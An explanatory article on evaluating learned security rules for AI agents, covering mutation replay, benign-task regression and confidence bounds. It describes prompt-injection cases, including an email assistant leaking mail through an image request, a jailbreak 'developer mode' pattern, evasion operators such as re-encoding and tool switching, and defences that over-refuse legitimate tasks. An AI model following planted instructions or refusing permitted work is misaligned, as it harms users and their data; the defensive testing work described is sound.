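# Testing learned security rules for AI agents with attack variants and benign tasks

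## What a learned security rule is and how it can fail

A learned security rule for AI agents is a restriction that software, usually a language model, writes from one or more observed attacks. Engineers have mostly written such restrictions by hand, diagnosing each new attack and editing the defence to match. In 2026, several research groups published systems that automate this work. A learned rule can be too narrow and miss a reworded copy of the original attack, or too broad and block legitimate work that resembles the attack.

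Each failure has its own test. Mutation replay runs variants of an attack against the defended agent. These variants are changed versions of the attack that still pursue the same harmful goal. Benign-task regression runs the same legitimate tasks with and without the rule to find which ones the rule breaks. Neither test can replace the other, because some very bad rules get a perfect score on one of them.

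### Agents and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent connects such a model to tools, so that its output can send an email, pay a bill or run a command. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model with fixed parameters plus a harness, the program that stands between the model and the outside world. The harness assembles the model's input from the user's task, the history so far, stored memory and installed skills, then turns the model's output into an action. Before carrying out the action, it can check, alter or block it, or wait for the user to confirm. The harness then adds the result to the history and repeats the process.

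Outsiders can reach an agent through those results, because the text of any email or web page it opens enters the same stream as the user's instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, to make it act against its user's wishes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces these attacks to LLMs' lack of a formal way to tell instructions from data.

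*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a flaw in a commercial email assistant. When asked to summarise recent mail, the assistant followed an instruction in one untrusted message and submitted the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an online form that the attacker controlled. It sent the data through an image request to a web domain that the product trusted. The company treated the flaw as a serious incident and issued a fix.

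### From a recorded attack to a rule

The learning loop has four steps: record, judge, write and apply. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) built a system, SED, that follows these steps closely. For each task, SED records the user's request, every action the agent took and every result. After the task ends, a language model judges whether the record is harmful. If it is, the judge adds a diagnosis that identifies what harm occurred, how the agent went wrong and which passage is the evidence. Another model call turns the record and diagnosis into one or more rules. When a new request arrives, SED retrieves the stored rules closest to it in meaning and adds them to the agent's instructions, leaving the model's parameters unchanged.

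SED writes a rule only after an attack has succeeded, so it can protect only later tasks unless the operators have loaded a library of rules from earlier attacks. SED also stores neither harmless runs nor refusals, so in its standard form the model that writes a rule is given the attack but no legitimate use of the same action to compare it with.

A rule in SED has six fields: a name, a description of the weakness, a scope, the conditions that signal a violation, the responses to make, and a note on the harm the original attack did. One rule, from a test on chat requests, covers prompts that set up a fictional unrestricted "developer mode" to obtain forbidden content. Its responses include rejecting the role-play while carrying out any harmless task it contains.

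That is a policy rule, a rule in plain language that a model reads and applies with judgement. A pattern rule is one that a program checks mechanically, typically a regular expression (a formula that describes a set of text strings). The harness compares it with each tool call before the call runs. HARD, Ruan and colleagues' system, writes both kinds, with a separate prompt for each.

The HARD prompt for pattern rules instructs the writing model to find the one tool call that caused the damage, and then the part of that call that made it dangerous, such as the system folder in a deletion command. If the harm lies in text the agent wrote rather than in a tool call, the correct output is no rule. The prompt for policy rules instructs the model to write the smallest set of general principles that explains the observed failures, without using regular expressions.

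The choice between the two forms affects both tests. A pattern rule always returns the same result for the same tool call, but it covers only the strings that its formula describes. A policy rule can cover wordings that nobody foresaw, but its result depends on how a model interprets it in each new case.

### Too narrow and too broad

A payload is the particular text or command that carries an attack. A learned rule overfits to the payload when it depends on details that an attacker can easily change, such as a phrase, a file name or an address. Any rule learned from a single recorded attack runs this risk, because the attack has many features and one record isn't enough to tell which of them made it an attack.

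In their policy prompt, Ruan and colleagues define an overfit rule as one that fires only on the exact scenario of the failure. They instruct the model that writes the rules to restate such a rule in terms of the capability being abused, such as data theft or gaining extra privileges.

Taken too far, that remedy causes over-refusal, where the defence refuses legitimate requests because they share words, tools or actions with an attack. The same prompt therefore includes instructions not to ban a whole capability that has honest uses, and to set conditions on authorisation, consent or provenance (where an instruction came from). Not every learned rule includes such a condition. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) induced SED to generalise from an attack that added an outsider to a private channel to a rule against membership changes in general.

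Collecting many narrow rules does not reliably avoid the trouble either. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also uses a guard with a growing memory of attacks, argues that the two failures are linked in earlier designs of this type. Such a memory covers only the forms of attack it already holds, and adding entries to cover more can make the guard more likely to reject harmless requests that resemble those entries.

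### How researchers measure the two failures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it by pairing user tasks with attacker goals in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software, which gives 629 test cases from 97 user tasks. Ordinary program code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the attack succeeded. They didn't use a language model as the grader because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the grader.

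Two further measures come from the same benchmark. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. Utility under attack measures how well the agent completes the user's task while an attack is present, and Debenedetti and colleagues count a case as a success only if the attack also had no side effects. The fourth measure, the false refusal rate, is the share of legitimate requests that the defence refuses. It overlaps with benign utility but differs from it because an agent can also fail a task through incompetence. Testers can blame a rule for a failed task only if they know that the agent completed the task without the rule.

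Studies define their measures differently enough that comparing results across them is risky. Choi and colleagues count every harmful request that the agent does not refuse as a successful attack, even if the agent fails to carry it out. Ruan and colleagues have a language model score the safety of the final state from 0 to 1 and count a score of 0.5 or less as a successful attack. They report utility under attack as a mean score rather than a share of tasks.

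An agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but completes no work. Le and colleagues therefore define the defence's goal as minimising ASR while keeping utility above a fixed fraction of what the undefended agent achieves. Without this condition, total refusal would be an optimal solution.

Some published defences come close to this. Choi and colleagues tested agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts, using jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request from the user. A guard called TrustAgent had an ASR of 0.0% against a jailbreak that alters characters in the request, but it also refused 80.7% of the harmless tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defences, reports a milder case. With the filter PIGuard in front of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the ASR of a fixed attack dropped from below 10% to 0.0%, while the share of ordinary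 tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time, so the 0.0% overstated the security that the filter provided.

Benign utility can stay high even when rules stop an agent from doing useful work under attack. Ruan and colleagues had several models write HARD's rules against attacks that plant text in an agent's stored memory. With GPT-5.5 as the writer, ASR fell from 63.9% to 20.3% and benign utility rose from 88.1% to 94.9%, but utility under attack fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. A user whose memory file contained planted text would have received almost no useful work from that agent. The benign score did not reflect this drop because it was measured on 25 separate, attack-free tasks from another benchmark.

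Choi and colleagues combine ASR and the false refusal rate (FRR) into a single score, F1, the harmonic mean of the share of attacks stopped and the share of legitimate requests admitted:

F1 = 2 × (1 − ASR) × (1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)]

A harmonic mean stays low when either of its parts is low. An agent that refuses everything scores 0, and so does an agent with no protection that falls for every attack. Both would score 0.5 with an ordinary average.

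### An invented example: the forwarded invoices

The following case is invented, along with all its numbers. A company uses an agent to read and sort its email. An attacker sends a message with a planted instruction, and the agent forwards several invoices to an address outside the company. From the record of this attack, a defence might write any of these rules:

- Rule A blocks all mail to the attacker's address.
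- Rule B blocks all forwarding to addresses outside the company.
- Rule C blocks forwarding that retrieved text requested and the user did not.

Testers create 40 variants of the attack, changing details such as its wording and the destination address, and collect 50 benign tasks, some of which involve sending mail to outsiders. Without any rule, all 40 variants succeed and the agent completes all 50 tasks, so the rule causes every later refusal.

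| Rule | Variants stopped | ASR | Benign tasks refused | False refusal rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: block the address | 4 of 40 | 90% | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0.18 |
| B: block all outside forwarding | 40 of 40 | 0% | 18 of 50 | 36% | 0.78 |
| C: block forwarding that only retrieved text requested | 37 of 40 | 7.5% | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.95 |

Rule A is overfit. It stops only the four variants that kept the old address. A team that replayed only the original attack and then ran the benign tasks would have seen the rule block the attack without disrupting any of the tasks.

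Rule B has the best ASR in the table, so a team that ran only the attack variants would choose it. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.64 / 1.64, or about 0.78, which looks respectable. But the agent no longer completes 18 of the 50 benign tasks because it refuses, for example, to send an invoice to the company's accountant or a contract to a customer. F1 gives equal weight to blocking attacks and completing benign tasks, so a rule that refused no benign tasks but let 36% of attacks through would also score 0.78, even though few companies would consider the two rules interchangeable.

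The same masking occurs in real results. Choi and colleagues report F1 scores on AgentHarm against a jailbreak that rephrases harmful requests persuasively. Their own guard scored 60.5% and an older one, GuardAgent, scored 54.8%. These scores are close, but their guard admitted 53.2% of the harmful tasks and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones, while GuardAgent admitted 35.8% and refused 52.3%. Choi and colleagues caution that F1 can obscure what matters most in a guard, and they report admitted attacks separately.

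Rule B's scores also depend heavily on the test sets. If none of the 50 tasks had involved outside forwarding, B would have scored a perfect 1.00. All 40 variants still forward an email, so none of them tests B against an attack like the Superhuman case, which a ban on forwarding would not have stopped because the data left through an image request.

Rule C comes closest to describing what was wrong with the original event, but it is harder to enforce. The tool call that forwards an invoice to an outsider looks the same whether the user or an attacker asked for it, so a regular expression that checks the call cannot enforce rule C. Rule C has to be a policy rule, or the harness has to track where each instruction came from. Suppose the planted text in the three variants that got past rule C posed as a note from the user. Three successes in 40 variants are weak evidence of how often such attacks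 succeed. If the variants were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 20%.

Suppose that in the one task that rule C refused, the user had told the agent to deal with whatever the morning's mail required, and a colleague's message asked for an invoice to be sent to the auditors. The request came from retrieved text, and whether the user had also made it depends on how the user's instruction is interpreted. Open-ended instructions like this are common in office work, and they also help attackers. In the banking tasks of *AutoDojo*, with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time where users left the choice of action most open, 23.2% in the middle group, and 13.9% where users had fully specified the task.

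## How a mutation replay test is built: from network exploits to agent attacks

Mutation replay is older than LLM agents. Security researchers were already using it in 2004 to test hand-written rules for intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of an attack. Many of these systems rely on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. In *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004) examined whether signatures still matched an attack after its form had changed.

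The weakness they were looking for is much like overfitting in a learned rule. Vendors hurry to release a signature when a new attack becomes public, so an engineer may write one that matches only the exploit in circulation (the code that carries out the attack) and misses other ways of using the same software flaw. A more general signature would catch more of them, but it might also match normal traffic.

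### Ten exploits against two detectors

Vigna and colleagues chose ten publicly available exploits. The targets ran on Linux, Windows and OpenBSD and used five network protocols, including those for web pages, file transfer and email. Some exploits took control of a server by overflowing its memory, some reached files outside the permitted folders, and one crashed its target. They tested two detectors, the open-source Snort 2.1.2 and RealSecure 7.0, a commercial product whose signatures were secret. They switched on every signature in both, but didn't need to read them because the test compares only the attacks sent with the alerts raised.

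For each exploit, they wrote a template to which a program could apply mutation operators at three layers:

- Network operators changed how the traffic travelled, for example by splitting it into smaller packets.
- Application operators used slack in the protocols, such as stray control characters that a server ignores, or a harmless exchange before the attack on the same connection.
- Exploit operators disguised or re-encoded the malicious content itself.

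The program could combine operators from different layers. A random seed fixed every choice it made, so the testers could regenerate any mutant exactly.

Some changes broke the attack, and ignoring a broken attack doesn't count as a miss for a detector. The testers therefore used an oracle to check whether each mutant had succeeded. Some exploits sent back an agreed string once they had taken control of the target, and others created a file in a known place. The testers removed every failed mutant from the results.

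Snort and RealSecure both detected all ten exploits in their original form, but mutants of six exploits evaded Snort and mutants of nine evaded RealSecure. An earlier evaluation had found similar versions of both products quite resistant to evasion when people applied many of the same techniques by hand. Vigna and colleagues attribute the difference to automation, because a program can test combinations that people don't have time to try.

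The evasions were often simple. In five of RealSecure's nine failures, one misplaced line-break character was enough to evade detection. The server accepted the request anyway, but the detector followed the protocol's specification strictly and discarded it as invalid. Agents have the same weakness wherever a pattern rule and a tool interpret text differently. A rule might look for one spelling of a folder's path while the file system accepts several.

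The study has two gaps that matter for anyone copying its design. For each exploit, testing stopped as soon as one mutant evaded detection, although the program could generate between about a hundred and several hundred thousand mutants. The results therefore show which signatures at least one mutant could evade, but not what share of mutants would evade them or which mutation operator worked best. Vigna and colleagues also left false alarms out of the evaluation, so a detector that raised an alert on every connection would have scored perfectly.

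### Fixing the harmful goal

A replay test for an agent starts with the attack's goal, which must stay the same while everything else changes. Testers should write the check for that goal before creating any variants, preferably in ordinary program code, as Debenedetti and colleagues did.

The check can also overfit. In the invented case of the forwarded invoices, a check that searched the outbox for the attacker's original address would miss every theft that used a new one, so the rule would appear to stop variants that had succeeded. A better check would determine whether an invoice reached anyone outside the company whom the user had not chosen as a recipient. It would also detect invoices sent through a shared link or a web request, which leave no trace in the outbox.

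The goal check also has to be separate from the rule. If testers count an attack as stopped whenever the rule fires, they will miss cases where the rule blocks one tool call but the agent achieves the same result with another.

### Choosing the operators

Each operator changes one feature of the attack, so a failure points to the feature the rule depended on. Six operators cover most of what an attacker can easily change in a prompt injection.

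| Operator | What the tester changes | Rules likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The phrasing, tone or pretext of the planted instruction | Rules tied to particular phrases |
| Encoding | How the characters of the instruction or of a tool call are written | Pattern rules that compare raw text |
| Language | The human language of the instruction | Rules whose examples are all in one language |
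| Carrier document | Where the instruction sits, such as an email, a calendar entry or a web page | Rules limited to one source |
| Tool | The action that does the harm, such as forwarding a file or sharing a link to it | Rules that name one tool |
| Order of steps | Whether the harm takes one action or several | Rules that check each tool call separately |

The value of a mutation operator depends on where the rule is applied. A pattern rule over tool calls checks only the call, not the planted text that led to it. Forty rewordings that lead the agent to make the same call therefore count as one test of that rule. To test it further, testers have to change the call with the tool, encoding and order operators. Wording matters a great deal for a policy rule, because a model has to recognise the situation the rule describes.

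A more deliberate set appears in a tool for testing agent skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular jobs. Skills often contain safety rules in plain language, such as a requirement to confirm before deleting anything. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, built SEFZ, which generates user requests and searches the record of the agent's actions for broken rules. Its 16 operators fall into four families, each aimed at an assumption that such a rule may contain:

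- Confirmation weakening (six operators) produces vague or second-hand agreement, to find out whether the agent accepts it as consent.
- Precondition skipping (five) uses urgency, claimed authority or a supposed earlier conversation to make a required step seem unnecessary.
- Action reframing (two) describes the restricted action with another verb, or blurs the context in which the restriction applies.
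- Resource redirection (three) picks a destination or an amount close to a limit, or sends data by an indirect route.

These inputs are ordinary requests. A separate model rejects any that resemble an attack, so Li and colleagues counted skills that broke their own rules and reported no ASR. The design can still be used for attack variants because its operator families are based on the ways a rule can be wrong, whereas a general paraphrasing tool changes only the wording. In the invoice case, Rule B blocks forwarding outside the company, which works only if the agent can tell which addresses are outside. An operator from the redirection family would test whether it can by using a domain that closely resembles the company's own.

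Li and colleagues tested how much model-guided mutation contributed to the tool's results. On 50 skills, the full tool found violations in 17, and the typical search took 5 attempts to reach a first violation. When they replaced the model-guided mutations with random choices from a fixed library of paraphrase templates, the tool found violations in only 8 skills, and the typical search took 14 attempts. A replay test built entirely from stock paraphrases could likewise miss attacks that a learned rule fails to stop, making the rule look more effective than it is.

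### Checking that each variant still works

A translated or re-encoded attack may no longer make sense to the agent's model. If testers keep such variants, the rule gets credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 variants no longer work, and the rule stops 30 of the other 60. The test would report an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%, even though half of the working attacks got through.

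The 2004 remedy was to run each variant on an undefended target and discard those that failed. This needs care with LLM agents, because an agent may follow a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. Suppose that each of 100 candidates succeeds in half of all runs. A single trial of each would leave about 50 in the set. If the testers replayed those 50 with a rule that did nothing, about 25 would succeed. Anyone who assumed an undefended ASR of 100%, because every variant had passed the check, would conclude that the rule stopped half the attacks.

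Repeating the validity check several times reduces the error. Testers can remove it by running the undefended agent again during the replay, on the same variants and for the same number of trials as the defended agent. They can then compare the two agents' replay results and use the validity check only to select variants.

The check applies only to the agent the testers ran it on. A variant that fails against one model may succeed against its successor, so discarded variants are worth keeping and retrying whenever the model changes.

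Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Copying*, use a stricter check in another field, smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer assets on a blockchain. They alter contracts with known flaws so that an AI agent cannot solve a security task by copying a published attack. For each altered contract they also prepare a version with the flaw repaired. They accept a change to the steps an attack requires only if four results hold:

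- The original attack now fails because of the changed condition.
- An adapted attack achieves the same harmful objective on the flawed contract and fails on the repaired one.
- Undoing the change makes the original attack work again.
- Normal operations still work on both versions.

The comparison with a repaired contract rules out harm unrelated to the flaw under test. Someone testing agents could similarly run each task with the planted instruction deleted from the document. If the invoices still leave the company, the agent is misreading the user's request, and that variant is weak evidence about the injection. When a variant evades a rule, the tester can also restore the altered feature and replay the attack. If the rule now fires, it depended on that feature.

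Peng and colleagues also include a control that changes only the contract's presentation or code that the attack does not touch, and they require the original attack to still work on the changed contract. The equivalent control for a learned rule is a trivially changed copy of the recorded attack. A rule that misses this copy is unlikely to catch a real variant.

### Holding out attacks the rule has never met

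Variants used to write a rule cannot also be used to test it. Given 20 variants of an attack, a model could write a rule that lists 20 phrases. That rule would stop all 20 variants and perhaps nothing else, so a perfect score on them cannot distinguish a good rule from a useless one.

The problem persists even if testers use a set of attacks only to choose among finished rules. Suppose a team tests ten rules on 30 variants, and each rule would stop 80% of attacks in the long run. If the rules' errors are independent, the best of the ten will usually stop at least 27 variants, or 90%, by luck alone. The team would pick that rule and report a score that overstates how well it will do on new attacks. A sound design uses separate attacks for writing rules, choosing between them and measuring the chosen rule. The third set remains a fair measure only as long as nobody uses its failures to revise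 the rule.

Testers should assign whole attack families to either the rule-writing set or the test set before any rule exists. If they instead split variants at random, an attack with 40 rewordings might have half in each set, and almost every test variant would closely resemble one used to write the rules. Randomly splitting a large public collection causes the same problem, because these collections often contain many near-copies of the same attack. Testers with only a few families can leave out a different one each time, write rules from the rest, and test on the one left out.

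The distance between the writing attacks and the test attacks determines what a good result means. There are three useful levels of holdout.

At the new-wording level, only the text changes, while the technique and the user's task stay the same. In the invoice case, another email asks for the same invoices under a different pretext. A rule that stops these variants does not depend on the original phrases, but it may still depend on invoices, email or the forwarding tool.

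At the new-task level, the attack uses the same technique while the agent works on a different task. For example, a planted instruction in a shared calendar might ask for a list of clients while the user is arranging a meeting. If the rule still works, that is evidence that it describes the technique rather than the original incident. This level matters most for most learned rules, because an attacker who knows a technique can easily use it against another task.

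At the level of new technique, the writing set contains no attacks from the family being tested. A rule learned from forwarded mail might be tested against an attack that leaks data through an image request, or one that hides an instruction in the agent's memory for a later session. Many good rules will fail this test, which isn't necessarily a defect. A rule against one technique can be worth having as long as nobody presents it as protection against prompt injection in general.

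A rule that blocks new attack techniques may have captured something common to many attacks, such as data leaving the company without the user's request. It may also block so much that few attacks of any kind could get through. Replay alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so the test also needs near-miss benign tasks.

The source of the variants matters at every level. If the same model writes the training and test variants from similar prompts, both sets will share its typical phrasing. Variants from another model or from people give a harder and more realistic test.

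### Running the replay

Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the mailbox, files and memory. Otherwise an early success can change the conditions for later trials, for example by leaving a shared folder open. If a defence learns while it runs, as SED does, testers who want to measure one rule also have to switch off learning during the replay, or the defence will learn from early trials how to handle later ones.

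The record for each trial should include whether the rule fired and whether the attacker's goal was met. If neither happened, the model usually ignored the injection, so the trial is not evidence that the rule works. If both happened, the rule probably covers one route to the goal but not another.

Testers should then report ASR separately for each operator. Suppose a set has ten variants from each of six operators, and six of the 60 attacks succeed, so the overall ASR is 10%. If all six came from the tool operator, the ASR is 60% for attacks that switch tools and zero for the rest. The overall ASR also depends on how many variants come from each operator. Adding 60 more rewordings that the rule stops would reduce it to 5%, even though the rule hadn't improved.

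Results from repeated runs can be reported as the share of inputs that cause a violation in at least one run, or as the rate of violations per run. Li and colleagues run each input three times and combine the records, so a single violation counts. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it produces higher figures than a rate per run. An attack that works in 20% of runs will succeed at least once in three independent runs about 49% of the time. Researchers who report only one of these figures should state which it is.

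### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a rule stops every attack in 60 trials. The observed ASR is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If it is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no successes in 60 is (1 − p)^60. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

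The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore just under 5%. With no successes, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 independent trials.

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 60 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The most familiar error bar hides this uncertainty. It estimates the standard error of a proportion as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate. When that rate is zero, the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the method also performs poorly away from zero. In simulated evaluations with 100 independent questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For small samples they recommend either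 a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is exact but tends to be wider than necessary. For zero successes in 60 trials, the two-sided Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both end at about 6%, slightly above the one-sided bound because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in each tail.

All of these calculations assume independent trials. Replay tests often break that assumption because testers run a handful of attacks many times each. Two runs of the same attack tend to end in the same way, so the second run adds less information than a new attack would. The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

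design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per attack and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same attack. When ρ is 0, runs of the same attack are no more alike than runs of different attacks, and when it is 1, every run of an attack ends the same way. If the 60 trials are 6 attacks run 10 times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is then 60 / 5.5, or about 11, which raises the upper bound from 5% to roughly 24%.

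| Trials, none with a successful attack | Correlation within an attack | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound on ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 attacks, 1 run each | none | 60 | 5% |
| 6 attacks, 10 runs each | 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 6 attacks, 100 runs each | 0.5 | 12 | 22% |
| 6 attacks, 10 runs each | 1 | 6 | 39% |

Increasing the trials from 60 to 600 by rerunning the same six attacks improves the bound by only about two percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5, reruns cannot raise the effective sample size above 12. Running 60 different attacks once each is far more informative than the original 60 trials and takes no more runs.

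Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on ordinary benchmarks that group related questions. On three of them, standard errors were between 1.1 and 3 times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping. The invented example falls within that range, since a design effect of 5.5 makes the standard error about 2.3 times as large. Pooling answers from repeated runs of the same question as if they were separate questions also violates the assumption of independence. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do much of the arithmetic, computing intervals and significance tests from a table of results for each test item.

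If every attack trial fails, the results can't be used to estimate the correlation ρ, because they look the same whether ρ is 0 or 1. Miller's formula for grouped data also gives a standard error of zero in this case. The correlation has to be estimated from other evidence, such as results from an earlier version of the rule that let some attacks through. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to count each distinct attack once and ignore the repeats, which here gives a bound of 39%.

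Variants of a single attack can also be correlated. The forty rewordings that all produce the same tool call count as one observation when testing a pattern rule. Similarly, five of RealSecure's nine failures in 2004 occurred because it could not handle a misplaced line break, so one repair might have fixed all five. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped data is also unreliable when the sample is small, and they favour Bayesian models that represent the groups explicitly.

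Splitting the results by operator makes each sample even smaller. If ten independent variants from one operator produce no successes, the upper bound on that operator's success rate is still about 26%. The breakdown can show where a rule is clearly failing, but zero successes in such small samples are weak evidence of safety.

When testers compare two rules, or an agent with and without a rule, they should replay the same variants in both conditions and analyse the difference in score for each variant. Some attacks are harder to stop than others under any rule, and pairing the results this way removes that variation from the comparison. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

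### What a fixed set of variants misses

Even a large set of independent variants supports a claim only about attacks like those in the set. Real attackers choose what to send, and they can repeat what works. In the invoice case, rule C let through three of 40 variants, and all three posed as a note from the user. An attacker who discovered this would use that disguise every time, and their success rate could be close to 100% rather than the 7.5% measured across all 40 variants.

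Intrusion detection researchers soon moved towards tests that adapt to the defence. In *Improving Signature Testing Through Dynamic Data Flow Analysis* (2007), Kruegel, Balzarotti and colleagues objected that existing tools generated their mutations "in a random, unguided fashion". They proposed observing how the detector processed its input and using this to choose the next test. Their co-authors included Vigna and Robertson, who had also worked on the 2004 study.

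SEFZ applies a similar idea to language. Some of its operators use a record of which earlier inputs the agent accepted or rejected to choose a next input closer to the boundary between the two. Li and colleagues reserve this method for narrow limits, such as an allowed list of web addresses or a maximum payment, which random changes rarely cross. Without this record, SEFZ found violations in 12 of the 50 test skills instead of 17. SEFZ also shifts its effort towards operator families that have recently done well. This helps it find holes, but the share of successful trials is not an estimate of ASR, because the search deliberately oversamples weak spots.

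The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although the original publications had reported rates near zero for the majority.

Testers should report the result of an adaptive test along with the number of attempts allowed for each goal, what the attacker could observe after each attempt, and whether the attacker had read the rule. The natural measure is the share of goals the attacker reaches within the allowed attempts. This share usually rises with the number of attempts, so a rule that holds up against 20 attempts per goal may not hold up against 2,000. A failed search is also limited evidence that the rule is secure, since a more skilled attacker might have succeeded with the same number of attempts.

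Fixed sets are still better than adaptive attacks for comparing versions of a rule. Because the variants stay the same, a team can trace a new failure to a particular edit. An adaptive attacker may try different attacks against each version, so a change in the score may come from the rule or from the search. Teams can combine the two methods by adding each successful adaptive attack to the fixed set, after the usual validity check. Once a team has used such an attack to rewrite the rule, testing the new version requires attacks that neither the rule's writer nor the earlier search has produced.

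## Pattern rules that pass their own tests: Agent Threat Rules and related studies

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open format for pattern rules that detect attacks on AI agents. Each rule must include at least one attack it should match and one harmless text it should not. In May 2026 the ATR collection held more than 400 rules. It matched 98.0% of the attacks in one public test set and none in two others, although every rule had passed its own tests.

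### Who writes the rules

An ATR rule is a short text file that contains one or more regular expressions, specifies which part of the agent's traffic to search, and lists test cases. According to Socket's *agent-threat-rules*, which republishes the project's documentation, an experimental rule needs at least one positive and one negative case, and a stable rule needs five of each. The documentation's sample rule looks for a command to disregard earlier instructions. Its negative case is a similar but harmless request to overlook a typo in an earlier message.

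Only some of the rules are learned. Agent Threat Rules' *Contribute* page describes an automated route in which a language model analyses a newly observed attack and drafts a rule and its test cases. The draft then goes through community review and a precision test. Volunteers also write rules by hand, and these rules are not learned. Other people describe an attack to a coding assistant and review what it writes, which counts as learning only if the attack was real.

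Human review may not reach every automated rule. DevOps Actions' *ATR Scan* (2026) reproduces the release note for version 2.0.17, which had 314 rules. The note lists a safety gate, an automatic merge and publication, with no human review between them. Agent Threat Rules says on its home page that automatic rule-writing expanded the collection from 462 to 652 rules. The published benchmarks score the whole collection together, so they cannot show whether learned rules do better or worse than hand-written ones.

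In one episode, new ATR rules were tested on cases that the project had not written. On 11 May 2026, a Microsoft coding agent submitted four test cases for two recently published software flaws, assuming that ATR covered those flaws. The project released two new rules 2 hours and 16 minutes later, and they matched two of the four cases.

### Ninety-eight per cent and zero

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) reports recall, the share of attacks in a test set that the rules flag. It gives the rule version and test set version for each figure. The table combines the May figures with those ATR published in June for version 3.5.0. Two of the test sets come from garak, NVIDIA's tool for probing language models for weaknesses.

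| Test set | Attacks | Recall, May 2026 | Recall, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, in-the-wild jailbreaks | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| garak, all attack families | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| hackaprompt | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1.3% | 2.1% |

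Adam Lin, who maintains the project, confirmed in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* that every rule in the low-scoring evaluations had passed its own positive and negative tests. A rule can pass its tests and still score low because whoever writes the rule usually writes the tests too, and on the automated route the same language model writes both. Passing shows that the pattern matches the attack its writer had in mind, but the test cases are not held-out attacks at any level.

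The low scores have different causes. JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench consist of direct requests for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. ATR is meant to detect prompt injection and similar attacks and, according to its documentation, leaves direct harmful requests to the model's own safety training. Low recall on these three sets is therefore not evidence that the rules overfit.

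The results on PromptBench and PromptInject are more damaging. The project describes both as collections of adversarial paraphrases that regular expressions cannot match, and it records the zeros as a gap in coverage. By that account, rewording caused the misses. To confirm this, testers would also have to run the rules on the original wordings, because rewording does not explain a miss if the rule misses the original as well.

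The broad garak set mixes the two causes. It includes attacks disguised by encoding or unusual characters. The documentation says the rules intentionally don't target these attacks, although its list of categories mentions encoded payloads. This exclusion explains the score, but attackers can still use encodings.

The 98.0% also needs some caution because the set it was measured on does not seem to be a clean holdout. Recall on that set fell to 97.2% in June, a loss of about five prompts, after the project withdrew a single rule. According to the documentation, that rule covered a garak variant of a role-play jailbreak, so at least one rule seems to have come from garak's own material.

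The collection grew from about 450 rules to 652 between the two measurements, but recall on most of these sets hardly changed. Only about 50 of the new rules target prompt injection, so this is a weak test of whether more patterns would help. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues that more patterns would not help with some threats. It distinguishes threats with a fixed signature, which a pattern can detect, from threats that depend on what an action means, such as where it sends data and why. New patterns can handle individual cases of the second kind, but the hard cases have no fixed text to match.

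### Zero false positives

The May benchmark table shows a false positive rate of 0.0% for almost every test set. Most of those sets contain only attacks, so the rules had nothing harmless to flag. According to the documentation, the rate is undefined in such cases, and the project records it as 0.

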